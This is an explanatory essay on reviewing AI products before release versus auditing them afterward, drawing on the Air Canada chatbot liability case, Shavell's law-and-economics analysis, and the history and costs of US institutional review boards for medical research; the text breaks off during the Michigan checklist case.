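# Reviewing AI products before release or auditing them afterward

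## What it means to review before release or audit afterward

Societies check risky products at two points. Before a product reaches the public, an agency, a committee or an outside tester may examine it and refuse permission to release it. Once people are using it, regulators, auditors and courts may look at what it has done and order changes or payment. Lawmakers and companies are still working out which check suits an artificial intelligence (AI) product, and the answer may well differ between a shopping assistant and a system that advises surgeons.

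Checking afterward is the older practice. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) describes how courts first made injurers pay, and regulators then gained the power to order unsafe products off the market. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1906) and the Federal Aviation Administration (1958) eventually gained the power to authorize products before sale. Ordinary consumer goods are still controlled mainly through lawsuits, with little use of advance approval. Drugs are controlled mainly through advance approval, which comes on average about twelve years after pre-clinical testing, and liability is rare. Aircraft fall in between, and the tests that preceded authorization of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner took less than two years. In medical research, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most US studies on human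 subjects before they start.

### The terms, applied to one chatbot

Suppose an airline wants to put a customer-service chatbot on its website. In a prior review, someone who can block or change the chatbot checks it before customers use it. A compliance officer or an outside examiner might ask it several hundred questions about fares and refunds, compare the answers with the airline's published rules, and withhold permission to release it until the two agree. Testing doesn't count as prior review if the airline is free to ignore the results.

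An audit comes after launch. Someone other than the team responsible examines how the chatbot behaves in use, or whether the airline kept the rules, perhaps by counting the wrong answers in a sample of last month's conversations. Monitoring is continuous. The airline collects complaints, refund disputes and abandoned conversations every day so that its staff notice faults. It matters who does the monitoring, because the airline probably did not build the underlying model. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, distinguish the provider, which makes a general-purpose model available, from the deployer, which builds it into a tool such as a customer chatbot. In their view, deployers are uniquely placed to discover emerging problems because they are closest to the users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied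 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for monitoring after deployment, and that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set it up. Monitoring that the law requires of a maker is usually called post-market monitoring.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. For example, in November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website and read in its reply that a traveler could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. On its bereavement page, however, the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that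 the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

A rollback withdraws a released version and restores the previous one. This can be quick for a chatbot, but it doesn't help a customer who has already bought a ticket because of a wrong answer. In a staged release, the airline would offer the chatbot to perhaps one visitor in a hundred and widen access as evidence came in. Financial regulators run a similar arrangement called a "sandbox", in which firms try products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, count more than 50 regulators that have adopted it since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it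 in 2015. They place Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 in the same category.

### False approval and false block

Whoever decides on the chatbot can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a product that should have been stopped, such as a chatbot that misstates the refund policy. A false block stops or delays a product that should have gone ahead, such as a sound chatbot that takes six months to get permission while customers wait on the phone.

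The people hurt by a false approval are often easy to find. Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot, two receipts and a sum of money in dispute. The people hurt by a false block can't be identified in this way. A customer who would have found the right answer at two in the morning from a blocked chatbot does not know that she lost anything, and no one could prove that she did. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page critical of the FDA, makes the same point about medicines. It adds that a false approval tends to correct itself, because injuries from a drug on sale attract attention, while keeping a useful drug off the market produces no evidence that would reopen the decision.

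This difference affects how reviewers behave. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission relative to errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse. Alexander Schmidt, then the agency's commissioner, complained of the pressure in 1974. He said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count (quoted in Capitalism Magazine's *Officially Killing Americans Courtesy of the FDA*, 2014). Both sources argue for a weaker FDA, so their estimates of the damage deserve some caution, but the argument about visible and invisible victims does not depend on their politics.

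Companies have the opposite bias, so that is not a reason to leave the decision to them. In the model Henry and colleagues use, a firm earns the same income whether its product turns out good or bad for society, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, in line with a common worry about AI, that developers are more optimistic than everyone else about the harm their products may do.

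Auditors can make the same two errors after release, by clearing a faulty chatbot or having a good one taken down. The victims of the second error are more visible than they would be under review before release, because people who were already using the chatbot will notice that it is gone and can complain.

### Shavell's four conditions

The Harvard law and economics scholar Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of when to rely on rules in advance and when to rely on payment afterward in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). His analysis rests on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. These considerations also apply to AI release decisions, although his two categories fit only loosely. Liability is only one of the checks available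 after release, and by regulation Shavell mostly means a safety standard that a party must meet before it may operate, which is broader than examining each product.

Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favors liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell supposes that each party knows how much harm it might do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across the group. The regulator must then set a single standard, and the best one requires the care that would suit a party of average danger. Low-risk parties spend too much on safety and high-risk parties too little. A uniform testing rule for chatbots would have this defect if it covered both a bot that gives shop opening hours and one that discusses drug doses. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to the danger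 it knows about.

The advantage disappears if the company does not know the danger either. Shavell extends the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about a common risk that the parties do not. Regulation can then correct companies that underestimate the risk. An airline surely knows its own refund rules better than any agency does, but it is less clear that anyone knows the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the subject and describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature.

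Limited assets and the chance of escaping a lawsuit together weaken a company's incentive to take care. In Shavell's model, a company bases its level of care on what it expects to pay, which is the smaller of the harm and its total assets, multiplied by the chance that someone sues. A start-up with $10 million in assets, whose product could do $100 million of damage with an even chance of a lawsuit, would expect to pay $5 million after an accident and would take the precautions appropriate to a $5 million danger. A safety standard that applies in advance avoids this problem because the company must comply whatever its assets. Air Canada could easily afford Moffatt's refund, but Shavell observes that even a large firm's capacity for harm often exceeds its assets. Insurance may not cover the difference, since Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers are trying to exclude AI-related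 liabilities from corporate policies.

Those who cause harm are most likely to avoid being sued when the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Moffatt is an exception, a customer without a lawyer who kept a screenshot and pursued an 880-dollar refund for fifteen months. If a chatbot overcharged ten thousand passengers by five dollars each, probably none of them would go to that trouble. An audit could find the fault even if nobody sued. This is a reason to treat audits and liability as separate tools, although both come after release.

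The evidence on administrative cost is mixed. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter published by the National Academy of Engineering, judges the tort system more effective for very unlikely events, because regulations are slow and expensive to write and enforce. But each tort claim is expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in US tort litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays victims without a tort suit, about 85% of the money goes to victims.

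Shavell concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible in relying on liability for the typical accident between private parties and on direct regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment. In the formal model, liability alone is best when companies expect to pay in full for the harm they do, and regulation alone is best when they expect to pay very little of it. In the wide range between, using both is best, and the required standard should be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. For the airline, that would mean a modest test before launch and full responsibility for wrong answers afterward.

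### A rough calculation

In Shavell's model, a party takes care and an accident happens or does not, but nobody learns anything in between or withdraws the product. Yet much of the case for checking AI after release is that some faults appear only in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues this about systems whose behavior depends on context and changing data. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study the resulting dilemma, in which information about harm arrives only once the activity is under way and stopping it is costly.

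A simple inequality, offered purely as an illustration, brings time into the comparison. Prior review pays when

p × s × (h × T + I) > b × d + c

The left side is the harm that review is expected to prevent. Review prevents harm only if the product has a serious flaw and the reviewer catches it. The public is then spared the damage that would have built up each day until a rollback, and any damage a rollback could not repair. The right side is what is lost by waiting. The values in the table are invented.

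| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious flaw | 5% |
| s | Share of flaws that review catches | 50% |
| h | Harm per day | $1 million |
| T | Days until rollback | 4 |
| I | Harm that no rollback can undo | $0 at first |
| b | Benefit per day | $0.2 million |
| d | Days of delay | 30 |
| c | Cost of the review itself | $0 |

With these figures, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $0.1 million, and the right side is 30 × $0.2 million, or $6 million. The airline should release the chatbot, watch it closely and fix what goes wrong, even though the example treats the review itself as free. Review becomes the better choice only if the irreversible harm, I, exceeds $236 million, because a 2.5% chance of preventing $240 million in total harm is worth $6 million. A misquoted fare will never cause that much harm, but a product whose failure could kill people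 might.

Four days is an optimistic figure for T. Moffatt read the wrong answer on November 11, 2022, and 89 days later, on February 8, 2023, Air Canada admitted that the wording was misleading. Raising T to 89 increases the left side to about $2.2 million, which is still too little to justify a month-long review. The length of the review matters more than T. At the original values, a check that takes less than half a day is worth doing, and an afternoon spent comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's own web pages might have caught the error about bereavement fares.

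Staged release fits the formula less well. An airline that offers its chatbot to 1% of visitors for 30 days gives up 99% of the month's benefit, about $5.9 million, which is nearly as much as it would lose to a review of the same length. In return, it learns from real customers and may catch flaws that no examiner would have thought to test for. Guerreiro and colleagues find such trials valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. They propose that a regulator either permit release at once or require a limited trial and use its results to choose between wider release and withdrawal. A trial can still mislead, because in their model early harm may differ from long-run harm.

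The inequality omits several things that could change the answer. For example, it counts delay but ignores good products that a reviewer blocks outright. Suppose review wrongly rejects 2% of sound chatbots, each of which would have produced $0.2 million a day for three years. Adding the expected loss of about $4.2 million to the right side would make review look even worse.

Deterrence is also missing, because the chance of a flaw, p, is treated as fixed. A company that expects a strict examination or a large damages award will test more carefully beforehand and so lower p. Such pressure can also be excessive. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that courts make errors and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. They suggest that complying with a safety standard set in advance should sometimes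 reduce or remove a firm's liability. Henry and colleagues reach a related conclusion for products such as drugs, whose benefits go largely to people other than the maker. Under full liability, the firm would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it would experiment too little.

Finally, the formula adds everyone's gains and losses together, regardless of who gains and who loses. In the example, releasing at once is better by $5.9 million on average, and much of that may go to the airline in saved wages. If the chatbot is faulty, particular customers suffer the $4 million of harm during the four days before the rollback. They are better off under this policy only if somebody compensates them, and Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to get compensation.

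## How medical research came to be reviewed in advance

Prior review of medical research in the United States developed through a series of separate decisions, beginning in 1953. Some were responses to scandal, while others were meant more to protect a hospital from lawsuits or to keep a government department from losing its authority to Congress. The resulting review boards have the longest record of any system in which a committee can refuse an experiment on people before it starts.

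### From one hospital to every grant

In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, opened the Clinical Center, a hospital where its scientists could study patients and healthy volunteers. According to the historian Schrag's *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009), a medical review committee there had to approve risky studies, and patients had to consent. Laura Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors*, traces today's review boards to this committee. In her account, group review also gave NIH legal protection. A researcher who injures a healthy volunteer can't defend the risk as treatment, so it helps the institution to show that a group of doctors had judged the risk acceptable.

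Outside the Clinical Center, the researcher usually made the decision. In 1963 Chester Southam, a respected cancer researcher, used NIH money to inject live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. He believed that the injections were safe and that the word "cancer" would upset the patients needlessly, so he neither explained the experiment nor asked for consent. At the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, researchers had been giving hepatitis virus to mentally disabled children since 1956. The parents had agreed, but only the school's research wing had places, so a child whose parents refused could not get in. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, an ethics committee had reviewed the Willowbrook study.

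Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, included both cases in a 1966 article listing 22 studies that he considered unethical or questionable. He blamed thoughtlessness more than malice and trusted a conscientious researcher more than any set of rules. According to Schneider (2005), in *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History*, Beecher wanted journals to judge, before publishing a study, whether the researchers had obtained consent and weighed the risks properly. Schneider calls this naïve. Review at publication would also have come too late for the patients in the study, although it might have deterred later researchers.

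James Shannon, the director of NIH, preferred review by committees. He was worried that medical research was moving from observation toward experiments with dangerous drugs and surgery. Schneider treats the policy that followed as a direct result of Beecher's exposé, but the dates only partly support that. NIH had set up a group to study research ethics in early 1964, and its parent agency, the Public Health Service, issued the policy on February 8, 1966, before Beecher's article appeared. Beecher had made the same charges in a talk in 1965, though, so he may have hastened the decision.

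Under the 1966 policy, an institution could not receive a Public Health Service grant for research on people unless a committee of the researcher's "institutional associates" reviewed the work. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. In effect, Shannon had extended the Clinical Center's review system to the whole country by making it a condition of these grants.

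It is less clear how much the committees changed research. A 1969 survey of 300 institutions, which the National Academies summarize, found that 34% of the committees had never modified or rejected a project. That could mean the proposals were sound or that the committees approved them without real scrutiny. A larger survey in the 1970s found committees demanding changes much more often, mostly to consent forms, but the revised forms were no more complete or easier to read than the others.

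### Would prior review have stopped the Tuskegee study?

While the Public Health Service was requiring review committees for its grantees' research, it was running its own experiment in Alabama. Beginning in 1932, its doctors observed the effects of syphilis in 399 African American men without treating them. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) recounts that the doctors let the men believe they were being treated. The study continued after penicillin had become a standard cure, and when other physicians diagnosed syphilis in some of the men, the researchers intervened to prevent treatment. The whistleblower Peter Buxtun disclosed the study to the press, and Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported it on July 25, 1972.

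Health officials considered the study in the 1960s, and in 1969 a panel of medical experts reviewed it and let it continue. The 1966 policy would not have helped, because it applied to grants and the Service was running this study itself. Even if the policy had applied, a committee of the researchers' associates would probably have approved the study, since the 1969 panel was made up of such people and let it continue despite knowing about penicillin.

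A board that applied today's criteria would have to reject the study. The men had not given informed consent, and no scientific benefit could justify withholding a cure from them. Yearly review would have raised the question of penicillin as soon as the drug became available. So the study is poor evidence against prior review as such, but it suggests that the choice of reviewers and the standard they apply matter more than whether they review a study before or after it starts.

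Publicity ended the study forty years after it began. Checks that depend on complaints had failed because the men in Alabama did not know that anyone was withholding treatment. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, knew that Air Canada had refused him a refund. The victims of a false approval are easy to find only if somebody tells them what happened.

### From the National Research Act to the Common Rule

A federal panel on the Tuskegee study recommended a permanent body to regulate at least all federally supported research on people. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill to create one in 1973, but could not find enough support. Meanwhile, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, feared losing control of the subject to Congress, so it hurried out its own regulation on May 30, 1974. Charles McCarthy, an NIH official who later ran the office in charge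 of the boards, conceded that skipping the usual internal checks had produced "a set of flawed regulations".

The regulation achieved its political purpose, as Congress left the department in control when it passed the National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on July 12, 1974. The act required institutions seeking the department's research grants to have a review board. The legal scholar Alexander Capron points out that it covered only research that the department supported or conducted. He was commenting on the Hastings Center's essay *National Research Act at 50*, which describes the act as covering all federally funded research.

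The Act also created a temporary commission of 11 members to identify the ethical principles behind the rules. Its Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires that researchers reduce risks and that the likely benefits justify the risks that remain. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, an obvious issue after Tuskegee. The commission did not rank the principles, so they give a board little help when they conflict.

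The department revised its regulation in 1981, and a presidential commission then urged every federal agency to adopt the same core rules. The commission thought this could take 180 days, but it took almost ten years. Fifteen departments and agencies issued the shared regulation, known as the Common Rule, on June 18, 1991.

The next revision took even longer. Officials began work on it about twenty years later, issued it in 2017, and put it into effect in 2018. It ended yearly review for most low-risk studies and required consent forms to open with a short summary of the key facts. Since 2020, NIH-funded studies run at several sites have had to use a single review board. But the government dropped or weakened most of its larger proposals, including one to extend the rule beyond federally funded research. Capron attributes this to so many changes having piled up that every one had an opponent.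 An AI rule that took a quarter of a century to revise would be out of date for nearly all of that time.

### How social science came under the same rule

The advisers who proposed the 1966 policy had medicine in mind, and one of them, Dael Wolfle, later wrote that they had not intended to cover surveys or questionnaires. Shannon thought that a psychologist who questioned an insecure person about sex could cause more trouble than a doctor with a needle. Social scientists consulted by NIH that June warned that committees might be overzealous or unqualified, or might approve studies without real scrutiny. In December the Public Health Service extended the policy to the behavioral and social sciences anyway.

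Stark argues that officials meant to regulate these fields from the outset. Schrag, who worked from the agencies' archives, agrees that officials thought about social science, but "just not very hard". His evidence is strong on this point. A survey for the national commission found reports of harmful effects in only four of 729 behavioral projects. In 1979 the department's lawyers proposed to exempt most surveys from review, and the health agencies objected without citing a harmful survey or a board that had prevented one.

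McCarthy answered that documented abuses were scarce because the policy worked. No evidence could count against this argument, since a policy that prevents every harm leaves the same record as one with nothing to prevent.

Critics had at least one clear case of a board blocking research it should have allowed. In 1975 the board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a researcher that he could not interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to resist school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. His colleague Ithiel de Sola Pool began a national campaign against the rules. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, proposed a simpler test, under which research on competent adults would need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or withholding something the person needed. Pattullo accepted that some conversations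 would do harm, but thought a free society had to tolerate that harm.

The 1981 regulation did not adopt his test but exempted most surveys and interviews. A survey needed review only if people were identifiable, disclosure could damage them, and the questions concerned sensitive behavior such as drug use. The Common Rule added damage to a person's reputation to the second condition and dropped the third, which brought many harmless topics back under review. In 1995 federal officials advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. Having to ask permission to use an exemption is still a form of prior review. The 2018 revision partly reversed this expansion by excluding journalism and oral history from its definition of research.

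### One study before a board today

Suppose a university researcher with a federal grant wants to know why nurses sleep badly after night shifts. If she only hands out an anonymous questionnaire, her study is probably exempt, and someone in the university's review office will confirm that. If she also takes small blood samples from healthy nurses, the study qualifies for expedited review, which covers listed procedures of minimal risk, roughly that of ordinary life or a routine checkup. One experienced board member can approve such a study, but only the full board can reject it.

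If a researcher wants to test an experimental sleeping pill, the full board has to meet. *Testimony on Suspension of Medical Research* (Puglisi, 1999) sets out the requirements, which remain much the same. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and a person with no other tie to the institution. A majority must attend, including the nonscientist. The board may approve the study only if it meets all applicable criteria.

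| Criterion | What the board might ask about the sleeping pill |
|---|---|
| The design minimizes risk | Will nurses drive home after taking it? |
| Risks are reasonable given the benefits and the knowledge expected | Is better sleep worth the likely side effects? |
| Selection is fair | Why recruit only the lowest-paid staff? |
| Subjects give informed, documented consent | Does the form mention every known side effect? |
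| Someone monitors the data for safety, where appropriate | Who can stop the trial if nurses fall ill? |
| Privacy is adequate | Could the hospital see who sleeps badly? |
| Vulnerable people have extra protection | Can a nurse refuse if her supervisor is the researcher? |

The board is not allowed to consider the long-term effects of applying the study's findings. For example, it could not object that hospitals might use the pill to justify longer shifts. The Hastings Center cites a comparison of 22 countries in which only the United States has this restriction. A board that reviewed AI products under the same restriction would have to ignore much of what worries people about them.

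Boards spend much of their attention on the consent form. It must explain the study's purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, how the researcher will protect confidentiality, what happens if the pill injures someone, and that a nurse may refuse or leave without penalty. Boards have often reviewed these forms badly. *VA Research* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined 138 approved forms at eight veterans' hospitals and found that 60% were incomplete or unclear about required information. One form, for a study of the herbicide Agent Orange, did not mention that the researchers would draw blood. Eight hospitals can't represent the whole country, but every board in the sample had approved some incomplete forms.

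The board continues to oversee a study after approving it. The researcher must get permission before changing the study, unless a subject is in immediate danger, and must promptly report unexpected problems. The board reviews a trial like this one at least once a year and can suspend it. In practice, this oversight is weaker than the review before approval. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000) reported that continuing review was a low priority at many boards, which knew little about what happened between researchers and subjects after approval.

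### What gives a board its power

A board's refusal matters because other institutions act on it. Agencies that have adopted the Common Rule may not fund research on people without a board's approval. An institution that wants the money must also file an "assurance", a written commitment to follow the rules, and the government can withdraw its acceptance. In 1999, according to Puglisi, most of the institutions with broad assurances had volunteered to apply the rules to all their research, whoever paid for it. The conditions on federal grants therefore came to cover unfunded work as well, such as a graduate student's interviews.

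The FDA has similar regulations, which cover trials of drugs and medical devices even when a company pays for them. Most medical journals ask authors to confirm that an ethics committee approved the work, so Beecher's idea now supports committees that he did not ask for. Universities can deny a degree or a promotion to a researcher who ignores the board. Boards have little power over research that needs none of these things.

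The same arrangement gives boards a reason to approve studies. A university's board belongs to the institution that will receive the grant, and an independent commercial board wants its customers to return. The United States had about 2,300 boards in 2023, and federal officials inspect only a small fraction of them each year.

### The suspensions of 1998 to 2001

For most of the 1990s the government did little to check the boards' work. The Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), a small office inside NIH, approved assurances on paper and made only one site visit between April 1997 and May 1998. In June 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) called for reform and warned that boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. OPRR then visited ten institutions by March 2000 and made seven suspend some or all of their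 federally funded research.

Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died in June 2001, when most of the suspensions were over and a different office was in charge. Popular accounts often misdate her death to 1998 and attribute this campaign to it. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in September 1999 also came after the best-known early cases.

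OPRR halted research at Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center in Chicago in 1998. On March 22, 1999, it withdrew the assurance of the veterans' hospitals in greater Los Angeles, after more than five years of correspondence about poor consent forms and weak review. Its staff had examined the records of nine recent board meetings and found that seven lacked a valid quorum. Four years earlier, OPRR had demanded that the hospitals set up a safety monitoring board for psychiatric research, and they had not done so. The Department of Veterans Affairs went further and stopped nearly all research there, although its officials told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the order was preemptive and that they had no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

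Duke University Medical Center came next. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) reconstructs the dispute from OPRR's letters. Inspectors visited in December 1998 and listed 22 deficiencies or concerns. They objected, for example, that two officials who handled the university's grants also voted on its review board. Duke reported on February 1 that it had removed the two, but OPRR found that they had voted at three meetings in January and February. OPRR stopped Duke from enrolling new subjects on May 10, 1999, and lifted the order on May 14. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reported that the order affected about 2,000 experiments. One cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. Duke said that the problems were administrative and that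 no patient had been harmed.

In June 2000 the government replaced OPRR with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), outside NIH. After Roche's death the new office inspected Johns Hopkins, and on July 19, 2001, it suspended federally supported research on people at the medical school and several affiliated institutions. OHRP (2001) reported that most new studies were never discussed individually at a board meeting, and that the medical school had no minutes for 18 of its last 21 meetings. The suspension stopped work on about 2,400 studies, and Hopkins called it "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous". OHRP accepted a plan of correction within days, and PBS (2001) reported that low-risk studies could resume while riskier ones were reviewed again.

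These inspections audited a system of prior review, and they found real failures. The quorum rule mattered because a meeting without a nonscientist was a meeting of professional colleagues, much like the panel that let the Tuskegee study continue. At Hopkins, the review board had failed to discuss studies as well as to keep minutes. The penalty was crude, however, because it stopped sound studies along with bad ones, and some patients lost access to treatment.

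Boards also learned from the audits what inspectors would look for. OHRP told Hopkins to record separate deliberations and votes for each study under continuing review, and recommended that the minutes include specific reasons for every required finding. At a national conference in 1999, a speaker from Rush-Presbyterian presented the top ten compliance problems and how to avoid them. The inspector general had already complained in 1998 about procedures of doubtful value, but the suspensions made neglecting the paperwork far more dangerous. In 2000 she praised the tougher enforcement but found that boards were spending too much effort on steps that might not protect anyone. She wanted inspectors to examine how researchers approached people in practice about joining a study, but neither OPRR nor the FDA had made that change.

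The suspensions had all been at medical institutions, but social scientists noticed the effects too. The National Academies reported that by 2003 researchers were complaining that boards reviewed minimal-risk studies as slowly as clinical trials. Some boards insisted on signed consent forms even when a signature could endanger participants by linking them to the study.

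## What ethics review cost: a heart attack trial and a hospital checklist

When an ethics board delays a study, usually nobody knows how many people the study would have helped. Two medical cases are more informative than most because the treatment worked well in both. One is a 1980s trial of heart attack drugs, which American patients could join only after signing a long consent form. Its results can be used to estimate roughly how many deaths delay caused. The other is a checklist for preventing infections in Michigan hospitals, where federal officials overruled a board that had been lenient.

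### The ISIS-2 trial

In the early 1980s doctors did not know whether to give heart attack patients streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The existing trials of such drugs had each enrolled 750 patients or fewer, and their results seemed to conflict. Aspirin was cheap and familiar, but hardly anyone had tested it in the first hours after an attack. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group tested both drugs in one trial of 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals in 16 countries (*Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, 1988).

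Each patient was randomly assigned to either streptokinase or a dummy infusion, and separately to either a month of daily aspirin or dummy tablets, so a quarter got both drugs and a quarter got neither. Patients could join only if their doctor was unsure whether the drugs would help them. The table gives the share who died of heart or blood vessel disease within five weeks.

| Treatment | Deaths with it | Deaths without it |
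|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Aspirin | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Both, compared with neither | 8.0% | 13.2% |

The two drugs together saved about one life for every 19 patients treated. Streptokinase caused some serious bleeding, including seven confirmed brain hemorrhages among about 8,600 patients, but it did not raise the total number of strokes.

Doctors in Britain could obtain consent by mentioning to patients that they would be taking part in research. In the United States, patients had to sign a 1,750-word form about the drugs, their side effects and the patients' rights while having a heart attack. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten of a book by the ethicist Simon Whitney reports that Harvard's board wanted the form to list every possible risk, including the taste of the aspirin. American doctors who always or never gave these drugs did not need the form, but those who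 wanted to find out which practice was right did.

Britain enrolled 6,213 patients and the United States 407. Relative to population, Britain recruited about 65 times as fast.

### Counting the deaths

Rory Collins, who coordinated the trial, blamed the American consent rules for the difference and put the cost at a few thousand unnecessary deaths or more. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000. Estimates of this kind multiply four numbers:

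deaths = eligible patients per month × lives saved per patient × rise in use of the treatment × months of delay

American hospitals admitted about 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987, and later data suggest that 31% of them could have taken a clot-dissolving drug. That makes about 19,600 patients a month. The treatment saved 5.2 lives per hundred. Before the trial at most 1% of American cardiologists used these drugs for heart attacks, and by 1998 about 76% of eligible patients received them, a rise of 75 points. With a delay of eight months, the result is

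19,600 × 0.052 × 0.75 × 8 ≈ 6,100

or about 25 lives for each day of delay. These deaths would not all have occurred within eight months. A late result postpones every stage of adoption, so the loss is spread over the years in which doctors took up the treatment. The lower published figure, 3,600, follows from a six-month delay with cautious values for the benefit (4.5 lives per hundred) and the rise in use (68 points). A total of 10,000 would require a delay of about 13 months.

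The length of the delay is the least certain of the four numbers. The ISIS-2 group enrolled patients from March 1985 to December 1987 and reported no pause, although Strahan (2023), in *From Oversight to Overkill*, a review of Whitney's book, writes that overzealous oversight paused the study for more than a year. The delay is the time the trial would have saved if more Americans had joined. Astral Codex Ten puts it at six months. All the countries together enrolled about 505 patients a month, so the trial would have reached its final size about eight and a half months sooner if the United States had enrolled as many patients as Britain, or about 20 months sooner if it had enrolled as many per head.

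The United States could realistically have matched Britain's total, since Americans would only have had to join at the same rate per head as Canadians. But the consent form may not have caused the whole gap. Spain enrolled 71 patients, about the American rate per head, and France recruited at only a seventh of the British rate. American rules can't explain either figure, so hospitals must have differed in other ways too. If the form accounted for half of the shortfall in American patients, the delay falls to about five months and the deaths to about 3,700.

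The estimate also assumes that doctors were waiting for ISIS-2, although they had other evidence. An Italian trial called GISSI had already found that streptokinase saved lives, and in January 1987 the committee monitoring ISIS-2 reported the same for patients treated within four hours. But GISSI did not settle the matter. *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, a history of research on the drug, describes an editorial on GISSI that called for more evidence. If ISIS-2 is credited only for aspirin, the gain falls to 2.4 lives per hundred patients, but the number of patients more than triples because almost everyone who has a heart attack can take aspirin. A six-month delay would still have led to about 6,800 more deaths if aspirin use had risen by the same 75 points.

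A few thousand American deaths is therefore a fair estimate if the form kept away a large share of the missing patients, which nobody has shown directly. The estimate leaves out patients in other countries, who would also have benefited from an earlier result.

The consent form slowed recruitment, and would have slowed it just as much if the board had approved the trial in an afternoon. The form may not have informed people well. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment by Lasagna and Epstein in which people who read a short consent form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as those who read a long one.

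### The Michigan checklist

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter, a tube placed in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* estimates that these infections occur about 82,000 times a year in American intensive care units and cause up to 28,000 deaths. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, promoted a program of five precautions, including washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. He introduced it across Michigan with the state's hospital association.

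Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported the results from 103 units in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. They measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The mean, which a few bad units can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The researchers compared the units with their own past, so other improvements could explain part of the change, but those improvements would have to be large to explain a fall of four-fifths.

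Johns Hopkins's board had decided that the project did not need full review because it would not use personal data about patients. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers expected no trouble from OHRP because every precaution on the list was already proven. They only wanted to know what happened when hospitals used a checklist.

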